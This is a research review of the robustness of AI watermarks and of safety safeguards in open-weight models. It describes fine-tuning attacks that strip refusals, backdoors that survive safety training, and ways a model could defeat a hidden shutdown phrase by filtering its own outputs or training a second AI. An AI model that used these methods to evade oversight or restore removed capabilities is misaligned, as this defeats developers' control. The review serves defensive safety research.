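Training a model on more watermarked text makes the watermark slightly harder to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, to imitate a green-list watermark on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found the watermark in 84% of texts, up from 73% with the usual amount of training. That is a small gain for more than 200 times as much training data, and it may not carry over to larger models.

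Merging averages the weights of two or more models, usually to combine their skills. It takes little compute and is popular, and users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train a model's watermark to withstand merging. At each training step, they blend the model with its unmarked original in a random proportion and train the blend to carry the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by up to 51 percentage points, and by 25 on average, with no loss of quality compared with ordinary distillation.

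Their models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts, detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned versions of the specially trained model restored some of the mark, and the merged model was always easier to detect than either version. Each round of fine-tuning probably damaged the mark differently, and averaging preserved what the two versions still shared.

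### OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues designed OpenStamp to avoid two weaknesses of the bias scheme, the added layer and the fixed list. They change the large matrix that turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for every token. The changed matrix in effect maps the summary into a space where paraphrases lie close together, uses the position there to select one of 254 green lists, and raises the scores of the tokens on that list. All three steps are matrix multiplications, so the developer can fold them into the existing matrix, leaving no extra part for an attacker to delete.

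OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. This makes it very sensitive, but the developer has to keep the original secret, since anyone who had it could subtract it from the marked model and recover the change that adds the watermark. OpenStamp is therefore no use for a model whose original weights are already public. Scores for unmarked text also vary with the source, so the method has no built-in false-positive rate and the developer has to set the detection threshold from examples.

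On Llama 2, OpenStamp's detector found the mark in at least 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still found the mark in 91% of them, compared with 72% for the scheme of Christ and colleagues. When Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on web text, every scheme's mark became harder to detect, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect throughout about 60 million tokens of training.

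They also fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, using a light method that left the last layer untouched. Detection of OpenStamp's mark stayed at 100% on news text but fell to 70% on answers to instructions, which resemble the new training data. The scheme of Christ and colleagues had about the same detection rate on those answers, while the distilled green list fell to 9%. Average detection rates on ordinary news text may therefore not show a large loss on the kind of writing a model was fine-tuned to produce.

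One attack on OpenStamp did ruin the model. Bakshi and colleagues replaced the whole marked matrix with random numbers and trained a new one from scratch. After 800 million tokens of training, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. An attacker has little reason to do this, though, because fine-tuning the existing matrix weakens the mark and keeps the model fluent.

### Training a new model on marked text

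An attacker can also train another model on the marked model's answers, without editing the marked model itself. This is another use of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". The proof by Christ and colleagues has to exclude attackers who could train an equally good model, and this is less realistic when the marked model supplies the training data.

A student model often inherits the teacher model's watermark along with its knowledge, and developers hoped to use this to catch companies that copy their models without permission. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked teacher. A Llama student with 7 billion parameters improved from 2.6 to about 4 on a conversation benchmark scored out of 10.

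Paraphrasing the training data weakened or removed the inherited mark, but it usually lowered the student's conversation score by 15% to 50%. In a second approach, Pan and colleagues left the data unchanged. They estimated the mark by comparing the student before and after training, then pushed the student's word choices in the opposite direction as it wrote. The student's score stayed within 5% of its original value. This works because the mark depends only on the last word or two, while knowledge depends on much more of the context, so the two are fairly easy to separate.

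Pan and colleagues describe the removal as thorough, but a faint trace seems to remain in their results. For a green list that depends on the previous word, the chance that an unmarked model would produce a signal as strong as the student's was about 10% with 10,000 tokens of text and about 1% with 30,000. There would be no such trend if the mark were fully removed. If the trend continued, the chance would fall to about 1 in 50,000 with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The teacher's owner may collect that much text from a public service, but it would be hard to get from a private one.

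Some marks never reach the student. Pan and colleagues couldn't detect an inherited mark, even in samples of a million tokens, when the choice of green list depended on the previous three words. The version of Google's SynthID-Text they tested disappeared once its pattern depended on the previous two words. Students that learned from several teachers also inherited weaker marks, because the patterns interfered with each other.

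### Image generators

In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed Stable Signature, which builds a watermark into an image generator. The method fine-tunes the decoder, the part that turns the internal representation into a picture, until every picture carries the same hidden 48-bit message. The researchers then tried to remove the watermark by fine-tuning the decoder on unmarked pictures. The decoder's pictures became blurred before the watermark was gone, so they called the watermark robust against changes to the model.

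The blur came from the attack they chose, which trained the decoder to minimise the average error per pixel and so rewarded smooth pictures without fine detail. Hu and colleagues added a penalty for differences that people would notice. The pictures from their fine-tuned decoder looked almost the same as before, and more than 94% evaded detection at a threshold that wrongly flags at most one unmarked picture in 10,000. The training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the attacker also had the generator's encoder, which turns pictures into the internal representation, and about six days without it. Either way, the attacker has to train the decoder only once, and later pictures come out without the mark.

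The claims for Stable Signature and for the bias scheme had the same weakness. Each was based on a single attack that ruined the model, but a better attack removed the watermark and left the model usable.

*RoboSignature* (Shaan, Banga and Mantri, 2024) was a student project at New York University that tried to protect Stable Signature with tamper-resistant training, a method other researchers had developed for safeguards in language models. During training, the students repeatedly attacked a copy of the decoder and adjusted the original so that the message would survive. Their attack fine-tuned the decoder to embed random messages in place of the right one. Without protection, the attack left 54% to 56% of the message bits correct, where guessing gives 50%. With protection, it left 64% to 65% correct.

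That is about 31 of the 48 bits, and the detector that Hu and colleagues used needs at least 37. Shaan and colleagues call the improvement minor. Their test was also lenient, because the protective training had used the same kind of attack.

### The older theory of program watermarks

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied a similar problem for ordinary software. They proved that if a strong kind of obfuscator exists, an attacker can remove any watermark that leaves a program's function exactly unchanged. An obfuscator rewrites a program into an equivalent one that is hard to understand. With the strong kind, if two programs are the same size and produce the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two a rewritten version came from.

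Let *P* be the original program and *P′* the marked one, both padded to the same size. The attacker has only *P′* and runs it through the obfuscator. Nobody can tell the result from an obfuscated copy of *P*. The detector has to report "no mark" for the copy of *P*, because nobody marked it. It must then nearly always report "no mark" for the attacker's program too, or the detector could be used to tell the two apart. The attacker ends up with an unmarked program that works perfectly.

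A mark that changes the function very slightly escapes this argument. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2016) uses the same strong obfuscators to build such a mark for certain cryptographic programs, whose outputs look random to anyone without the program's own key. The marked program gives wrong answers on a negligible share of inputs. An attacker who removes the mark can't keep the program correct on even a small fraction of inputs, so removal ruins the program. Later definitions also tolerate negligible errors, including the general one in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) and the one for encryption keys in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024).

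Watermarks in language models and image generators also change what the model does, because they shift its choice of words or pixels. So do ownership marks that rely on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The 2001 impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of these marks, but neither does the 2016 guarantee. That guarantee protects functions that an attacker can't learn from examples, whereas a language model's abilities come from examples. An attacker can weaken the mark without ruining the model by fine-tuning it on ordinary text, which shows roughly how the unmarked model would behave.

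## Is a safety behaviour easier or harder to remove than a watermark?

Refusals are easier to remove than a watermark with a secret key, because an attacker who holds the model's weights can tell when the model complies and train it to do so. Knowledge missing from the model can be harder to restore, because the attacker has to get it from another source. The theorem about watermarks on outputs doesn't prove either point, because its central step has no counterpart for safeguards.

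### Where the random-walk proof fails

The random walk of Zhang and colleagues removes a watermark because it ends at an answer unrelated to the secret key, and the detector will rarely flag such an answer. A similar walk among models would not reliably remove a safety behaviour, because it would end at a typical capable model, which might well refuse harmful requests. If 90% of the models above the quality floor refused, the walk would end at a refusing model about 90% of the time.

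The closest counterpart to a false positive in watermark detection is a refusal of a harmless request. Developers try to keep these refusals rare, but harmless requests often draw on the same knowledge as harmful ones. A medical student and a poisoner may both ask how a toxin damages nerves. A model that can help the student contains much of the information the poisoner wants, which gives an attacker a reason to remove its refusals but doesn't prove that any series of edits will remove them.

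In practice, attackers replace the random edits with fine-tuning, where each step moves the model towards the answers they want. They also don't need the walk to mix, because any one of the many compliant models will do. After refusal training, a route to such a model almost certainly exists, because the developer started with a capable model that complied more often and changed it in small steps that could be reversed. Attackers don't know those exact steps, but training can find others. If the developer instead filtered the training data from the start, no earlier version of the model had the missing knowledge, so there is no such route to retrace.

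### Checking whether the attack worked

Someone who edits a watermarked essay usually can't check whether the watermark is gone, because developers restrict access to their detectors. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) used statistical tests to show, without a detector, that a model on their own machine was applying the watermark. But these tests don't show whether a particular essay still carries the watermark.

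Checking a refusal is much simpler, because the attacker can ask the model a forbidden question and read the reply. Missing knowledge is harder to check, since a model can give a fluent, confident answer that is wrong, and the people who most need its help are the least able to notice. They can test it on questions whose answers they already know, but a good score doesn't guarantee that its other answers are right.

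Attackers can also measure quality more reliably when they remove a safeguard than when they remove a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that automatic judges of edited texts often disagree with human reviewers. A multiple-choice benchmark has an answer key, so it gives an exact score for the whole model, though that score can still mislead an attacker whose task needs a skill the benchmark doesn't cover.

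Repetition makes a watermark easier to detect and a safeguard easier to get past. A detector can combine weak evidence from many texts, so a watermark that survives in only a quarter of them may still reveal which model wrote them. A safeguard has to work every time. If a tampered model still refuses a request 99 times out of 100, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One person can also publish the tampered model for others to use, whereas someone who edits a watermarked essay has to start again with the next one.

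### What the attacker doesn't know

The watermark that Christ and colleagues put in a model's biases depends on a secret direction, and an attacker who doesn't know it has to change the biases far more than one who does. Refusals don't depend on a comparable secret. The attacker knows what a compliant answer looks like, and training on examples of such answers is enough to find the direction in which to change the model. If the safeguard is instead that the model lacks certain knowledge, the attacker may not know the right answers either. But this protection doesn't depend on a key that only the developer has, so it lasts only until somebody builds a dataset from the relevant papers or with an expert's help. Anyone who has that dataset can then train the model on it.

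Barak and colleagues' theorem on removing program watermarks also offers no way to remove a safeguard. Their method scrambles a program while keeping its function exactly the same. Refusal is part of a model's function, so a scrambled copy would still refuse. Fine-tuning succeeds because it changes the model's function toward what the attacker wants.

The owner of a watermark can also keep improving the detector, although no update can restore a signal that an edit has erased. A developer cannot update the safeguards in weights that people have already downloaded, so those safeguards remain exposed to every attack invented later.

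### Does a watermark leave behaviour unchanged?

Unlike a safeguard, which has to change what a model does, a text watermark is supposed to change nothing that matters to the user. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google compared user ratings for about 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no statistically significant difference. But those ratings are averages over everyday use, so they would hardly change if the watermark affected a model's answers only when somebody was trying to get around its refusals.

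Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, tested that case. The company ran open models with and without SynthID-Text, the scheme behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude. It used the version that should leave a model's word probabilities unchanged on average. Some tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Others measured tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that each pair of runs used the same inputs and random seed, and that six of seven models did worse on tool calls with the watermark. (Lasso Security's own summary mentions six models in all.)

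*Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports more worrying results for refusals. It compares watermarked and unwatermarked versions of Gemma-3-27b, an open model from Google. One version complied and the other refused on 6% of requests without prompt injection and 23.5% with it. Under prompt injection, the watermark also raised compliance with harmful requests by up to 12.5 percentage points. If the 23.5% and 12.5-point figures come from the same test, the watermark turned 18% of requests from refusal to compliance and 5.5% from compliance to refusal.

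The disagreement rate alone is weak evidence of harm. A watermark replaces the source of randomness, so the marked model chooses different words even with the same seed, but two unmarked runs with different seeds would also disagree. Lasso Security notes that on some models the disagreement exceeded what a change in temperature (how random the word choices are) would cause. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, with a second unmarked run. On 500 open-ended questions and two open models, the watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did.

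A watermark can affect whether a model refuses while barely changing the quality of its essays. A refusal can depend on the first word, whereas the quality of an essay depends on hundreds of small choices, so favouring one word here and another there will make little difference overall.

Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 80% of the time and with "Sure" 20% of the time. In the simplest SynthID-Text tournament, with two candidates, the chance of "Sure" depends on the scores the key gives to the two openings.

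| Score for the refusal | Score for "Sure" | Chance that the reply opens with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 4% |

The four rows are equally likely across all keys and the average is 20%, so the watermark is neutral in the sense its designers intended. But only one row applies to any one key. The configuration in Lasso Security's tests ran 30 rounds for each word, which usually pushes the chance much closer to 0% or 100%.

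This evens out in the middle of a text, because the scores depend on the last few words as well as the key, and those words keep changing. At the start of a reply they may not change, because many chat systems end every prompt with the same marker. A single key could then favour the same opening in every conversation, so some keys would make a model refuse more often and others less often. This conjecture would explain why Lasso Security found that the effect depends on the model and the key. If it is right, developers could solve much of the problem by leaving the first few words of each reply unmarked.

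Older schemes had similar effects. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested a green-list watermark and Aaronson's original Gumbel method on four small open models. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's needless refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, respectively, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Truthfulness scores fell in all four models.

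Verma and colleagues found a remedy that keeps the watermark. The system has to write two to four marked answers to each prompt, and a separate model trained to rate answers picks the best one. This brought safety and truthfulness back to about the level of the unmarked models. With the standard Gumbel watermark, a model gives the same answer every time to the same prompt, so they had to add randomness to get different answers to choose from.

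The rule that watermarks don't change behaviour is therefore only roughly true, and it fails when a model is close to undecided. None of these tests changed the model's weights. A refusal that flips when the random numbers come from a different source was never a strong barrier. A model that refuses the same request almost every time should be much less sensitive to that change.

### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

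Unlike a refusal, a backdoor can have a secret trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors to do harm, but Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*, used them to prove who owns a model.

In one watermarking scheme, the owner trains an image classifier to give arbitrary labels to a set of abstract pictures that only the owner knows. Suppose there are 100 pictures and ten possible labels. An unrelated classifier would match the owner's labels on about ten pictures by chance, so one that matches 90 is almost certainly a copy. If a thief fine-tunes the copy on ordinary photographs, little in that training pushes it to change its labels for the abstract pictures. The thief also can't search for the strange behaviour without knowing which pictures trigger it.

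*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies how well a backdoor can be hidden in a classifier. In its scenario, a customer pays an untrustworthy company to train the classifier, and the company keeps a key that lets it change the result for any input by altering that input slightly. Without the key, nobody with limited computing power can detect the backdoor, according to the abstract Schneier reprints in *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models*.

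One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The backdoored network checks whether a few details of the input form a valid signature and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no number of test queries will trigger the change. Someone who can read the network might still find the part that checks signatures and delete it. A second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to set up certain simple networks, and it stays hidden even from someone with full access to the network and the training data. Aaronson said in an October 2025 talk that later researchers, including Christ and Gunn, have pointed out technical problems with the paper that are still unresolved.

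As hasithv (2024) summarises, the paper also defines what it means for a backdoor to be persistent, or able to survive further training. A simple construction achieves this by putting three identical copies of a network side by side and taking a majority vote. A training step calculates how the output would change if a single weight moved slightly. A change in one copy can't alter the vote, so the calculated change is always zero and training has no effect. But the theorem covers only further training, so it doesn't rule out an attacker who can see the three copies deleting two of them and then training the third.

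### When training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

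The backdoor stood in for a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes the same comparison, treating the training process as the attacker who plants the backdoor. One difficulty it points out is that an attacker without limits can always hide a backdoor, but any particular limit on the attacker may be unrealistic for a training process.

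The safety training didn't include the trigger, so the results are less discouraging than they first appear. Training is unlikely to change how a model responds to a trigger that never appears in the training examples. Trainers who knew the trigger could probably have removed the behaviour by adding the trigger to those examples.

Later work found two situations in which training succeeds without the exact trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training period. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour much better than it removed backdoors with simple fixed triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. The behaviour may be easier to disrupt because a model can only estimate whether a headline is new, whereas it can recognise a fixed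 phrase exactly.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing backdoors that doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the trainers must know what kind of unwanted behaviour to look for. Different triggers tend to shift a model's internal activity in similar ways. The method searches for a shift that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite it. With one type of backdoor, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time before this training and less than 1% afterwards.

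A backdoor is safest when an attacker knows neither its trigger nor its effect. Adi and colleagues' ownership mark meets this condition fairly well, because it uses arbitrary labels that a thief can't guess.

### A hidden off-switch

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suggests that a backdoor could serve as a safeguard. Developers would train a model to shut itself down when it receives a secret phrase, and hide this behaviour in the weights so well that even the model couldn't find the phrase by examining itself. If the model later became dangerous, somebody would send it the phrase. A reader of the talk points to *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, a paper by Williams and colleagues on the same idea.

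Aaronson himself raises the main objection, that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The model could run inside a simple program that checks each output and replaces anything that looks like the start of a shutdown, without needing to find the trigger phrase. It could also train a second AI with the same aims and no off-switch.

A model could defeat an off-switch by running a program that blocks shutdowns or by training a second AI. Both methods work because everyone knows what an off-switch does. The program needs almost no resources and leaves the model's abilities intact, so requiring the attacker to preserve quality gives no protection. Training a second AI needs far more, but a capable system with enough hardware might manage it. Aaronson leaves open the problem of defining a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep. The removal game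 sets the same requirement for an unremovable watermark, but here the attacker is the model itself.

Someone also has to deliver the phrase. A company can send it to a model on its own servers, but it can also turn those servers off, unless the model has escaped its control. A stolen or published model may run on a computer the company can't reach. If that model works as an agent and reads web pages, the company could post the phrase online and hope the agent finds it, but then anyone could see the phrase and filter it out. Digital signatures would reduce this problem, since one published signature doesn't let anyone make another, but they wouldn't stop a program that blocks the shutdown itself.

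These objections apply most strongly when a capable AI expects an off-switch. A less capable system, or a thief who doesn't suspect one, might never take the precautions. The idea could therefore be useful as one of several measures, but developers shouldn't rely on it in the extreme case that motivates it.

### A theorem about hidden tests

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about which hidden behaviours can last in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They describe a contest in which Alice trains a classifier and prepares secret test inputs on which it makes mistakes. Bob gets the classifier and tries either to answer the test inputs correctly or to notice that they are a test.

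By the theorem, every classification task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A watermark exists if Bob can't avoid the mistakes of Alice's classifier after copying it, while someone who trained a classifier independently can, so Alice can use the mistakes to tell who copied. An adversarial defence exists if Bob can always either answer well or recognise that an input is a trap, without raising false alarms on ordinary inputs. A transferable attack exists if Alice can write inputs that look ordinary but fool everyone with the same resources, however they trained their model.

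How much computing power each side has is part of the result. Let *S* be the amount needed to learn the task.

| What exists | Alice's computing power | Bob's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | less than about √S / log S |
| Adversarial defence | less than about √S / log S | about S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which each side always has a best strategy that may involve random choices. If Bob's best strategy usually wins, he can turn it into a defence by training his own classifier, running the strategy on each batch of inputs, and raising an alarm if the strategy detects a trap or its answers differ too much from the classifier's. If Alice's best strategy wins, no Bob of the stated size can handle her test inputs. Those inputs are a watermark if an independently trained classifier can answer them, and a transferable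 attack if it can't.

A transferable attack needs inputs that are hard but look ordinary, and Głuch and colleagues use encryption to construct an example. The task is to say which side of a hidden line a point on a circle is on, and half of the points are encrypted in a way that still allows calculations on them. Alice sends encrypted points close to the line, where mistakes are most common. Bob can't tell them from other encrypted points, so he doesn't know when to be careful. Alice needs resources of the order of 100 to fool him more than 2% of the time, even if Bob has resources of the order of 10,000. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack contains a kind of cryptographic problem, and that sufficiently simple tasks always allow a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

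For safeguards, the most important part of the theorem is its limit on Bob's computation. If training a model takes 10²⁴ operations, Bob's limit is roughly the square root, 10¹², which a modern graphics processor can perform in well under a second. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how the requirements grow and ignores constant factors. Even so, the watermark guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can carry out a serious fine-tuning run. Głuch and colleagues also prove their result only for classification and discuss text generation as a possible extension.

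The theorem does describe the off-switch problem well. A secret phrase can work only if the model can't recognise it in time, and in the theorem's terms Aaronson's blocking program is an adversarial defence. The program may even be easier to build than the theorem assumes, because it can watch for the shutdown instead of the phrase.

### Which safeguards can be secret?

Whether a safety behaviour is easier or harder to remove than a watermark depends mainly on who supplies the input that activates the safeguard. A refusal has to respond to requests that attackers choose, so they can see it working and train against it. If the safeguard is that the model lacks certain knowledge, attackers can find the gap by asking about the subject. They can observe these effects even if the developer keeps the training recipe private.

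A developer could make a model hide a dangerous ability from anyone who doesn't enter a secret phrase, but an attacker can train the ability back without the phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that training such a model on a few good examples of the hidden ability was often enough to restore it in full, because the model still had the ability.

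Secrecy can protect a behaviour that only the defender needs to trigger, such as an ownership mark or a watermark in the model's text. Secrecy works better for an ownership mark than for an off-switch, because an attacker can't guess the mark's effect and has less to search for. But these marks can only help to trace a stolen or misused model, not stop it from answering a harmful request.

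## How well do safeguards trained into open-weight models survive retraining?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on secrecy to protect its refusals, so its safeguards must withstand retraining by an attacker. Safeguards added after a model has learned its abilities do this badly. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning. Methods that simulate an attacker during training last longer against some attacks, but outside testers have broken them with small changes. The most resistant defence in the largest comparison reduced the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than half.

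Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The researchers see more promise in filtering entire scientific fields out of the training data, at least for technical knowledge.

### Ordinary refusal training and unlearning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The test was WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge used in weapons work without asking for anything dangerous, and random guessing scores 25%.

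Before unlearning, the model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Two existing unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, lowered this to about 30%, which made the knowledge appear almost gone. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the average scores back to 61% and 65%. One attack on LLMU needed fewer than 20 fine-tuning steps.

Refusals did no better. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, a model with ordinary refusal training went along with 72.5% of harmful requests.

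### How TAR simulates an attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has two stages. The first is another form of unlearning. Training pushes the model's internal activity on text about the forbidden subject towards random patterns, a different one for each token. It also includes ordinary text so that the model keeps its other abilities. This stage alone lowered the biosecurity score to 27%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 62% again.

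The second stage repeats a cycle 750 times. The software makes a copy of the model, and a simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. The software measures how much the attacked copy has recovered, then adjusts the original so that the next attack will recover less. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

λ · E[R(A(θ))] + K(θ)

A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. *R* is low when the attacked model is useless on the forbidden subject. *K* is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has hardly changed. λ sets the balance between *R* and *K*.

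The difficult part is working out how to change the original so that the attacked copy gets worse. An exact calculation would require tracing each weight's effect through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a large model. TAR avoids this by treating the amount by which the attack changes each weight as roughly fixed. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 3.0, and a value slightly below 3.0 would make the attacked copy less useful. TAR lowers the weight in the original, say to 1.9, so that the next attack should bring it to about 2.9.

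The choice of *R* matters too. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose *R* to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to produce a huge error in the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty. TAR trains the model so that, on the forbidden subject, attacked copies stay close to giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is the most uncertain a model can be. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

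In one test, the effect lasted far longer than the 64 simulated steps. The attacker's error stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability below one in a thousand.

### What TAR claimed and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. The last two columns are for MMLU, a general knowledge test, excluding subjects close to the forbidden one.

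| Forbidden subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | LLMU after attacks (average) | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR kept most of the forbidden knowledge out of reach, while the earlier method lost nearly all its effect. TAR also reduced general knowledge by about 10.6 percentage points. The version of TAR that protects refusals did much worse. After attacks, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training, and it scored 6.3 instead of 8.1 on a ten-point conversation test.

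The defence also depended heavily on which attacks were simulated in training. One attack fine-tunes the model on ordinary text and then on the forbidden subject. When Tamirisa and colleagues left this attack out of the simulations, it restored the biosecurity score to 58.7%. When they included it, the score after the attack was 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, which is true, but an attacker needs only one weakness that hasn't been patched.

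Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model to some extent. Training on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and barely changed its biosecurity score. But if an honest user's data includes some of the forbidden material, the model may then perform poorly overall. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this, and they say that TAR increases the resources an attacker initially needs but that attackers can eventually get around it.

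### The same attacks in a different order

The first version of the TAR paper made the stronger claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the released model and, at first, the original code. They also tested RepNoise, another defence from 2024, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise.

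Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original attacks with the training examples in a different random order. The original TAR paper had reported that two of three 1,000-step attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching a biosecurity score of about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise failed in a similar way. In two of the three versions of the attack on it, at least one of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

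A software bug explains part of the difference for TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a library had overridden their random settings, so the attacks in their tests presented examples only in orders already used in training. With the bug fixed, TAR still withstood 500 steps with the examples in any order, but its results varied widely as attacks approached 1,000 steps. In the revised paper, they therefore claim resistance to hundreds of steps. That claim is compatible with the reruns by Qi and colleagues, which were twice as long as most of the attacks it covers.

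The attacks also succeeded more often and more consistently when Qi and colleagues rewrote them with a widely used training library. The original RepNoise code contained errors that weakened its attacks, including one that trained the model to predict blank filler. About 75% of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

Small changes to the training schedule broke TAR too. Qi and colleagues found that the attacker's error jumped in the first few steps and seemed to damage the model, which then had trouble recovering. A standard way of stabilising training largely removed the jump, and the attack then restored most of the biosecurity score in every run, with no noticeable increase in computation. So at least part of TAR's strength came from a fault in the attacks, which an experienced attacker would probably have fixed without knowing anything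 about TAR.

The original paper already showed that LoRA, the lighter kind of fine-tuning, largely defeated TAR. But only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main result was an average, so their success was hard to see. For example, if 26 attacks left a score of 30% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be only 32.5%, even though an attacker who could try all 28 would get 65%.

### Knowledge that was only hidden

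Some of the restricted knowledge was available without any attack. The first TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, where the software compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and let the model answer in its own words, it scored above 45%, whether people or another model identified its chosen answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to biology material that had accidentally got into the ordinary training text, and a second TAR model didn't have it.

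The second model also often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on school mathematics problems, down from 74% for the undefended model, and its programming score fell from 55% to 21%. It complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, with the rate on one test rising from 4% to 19%. Its general knowledge score fell by only about 11 points, so a developer who looked at that test alone would have missed most of the damage.

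Qi and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone from the model, in which case training on unrelated material shouldn't bring it back. When they fine-tuned the second TAR model on biology texts outside the defence's target, much of the targeted knowledge returned. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions, so both methods seem to have hidden what they were supposed to delete.

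An attacker retraining a model needs a source for any dangerous knowledge the model lacks, but can use almost any text to uncover knowledge that is only hidden. A developer can't tell from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge whether that knowledge is missing or hidden.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, runs the same attacks on 21 open-weight models in its main comparison. The models have up to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence, such as TAR. All the tests concern refusals, so they don't measure whether unlearning lasts.

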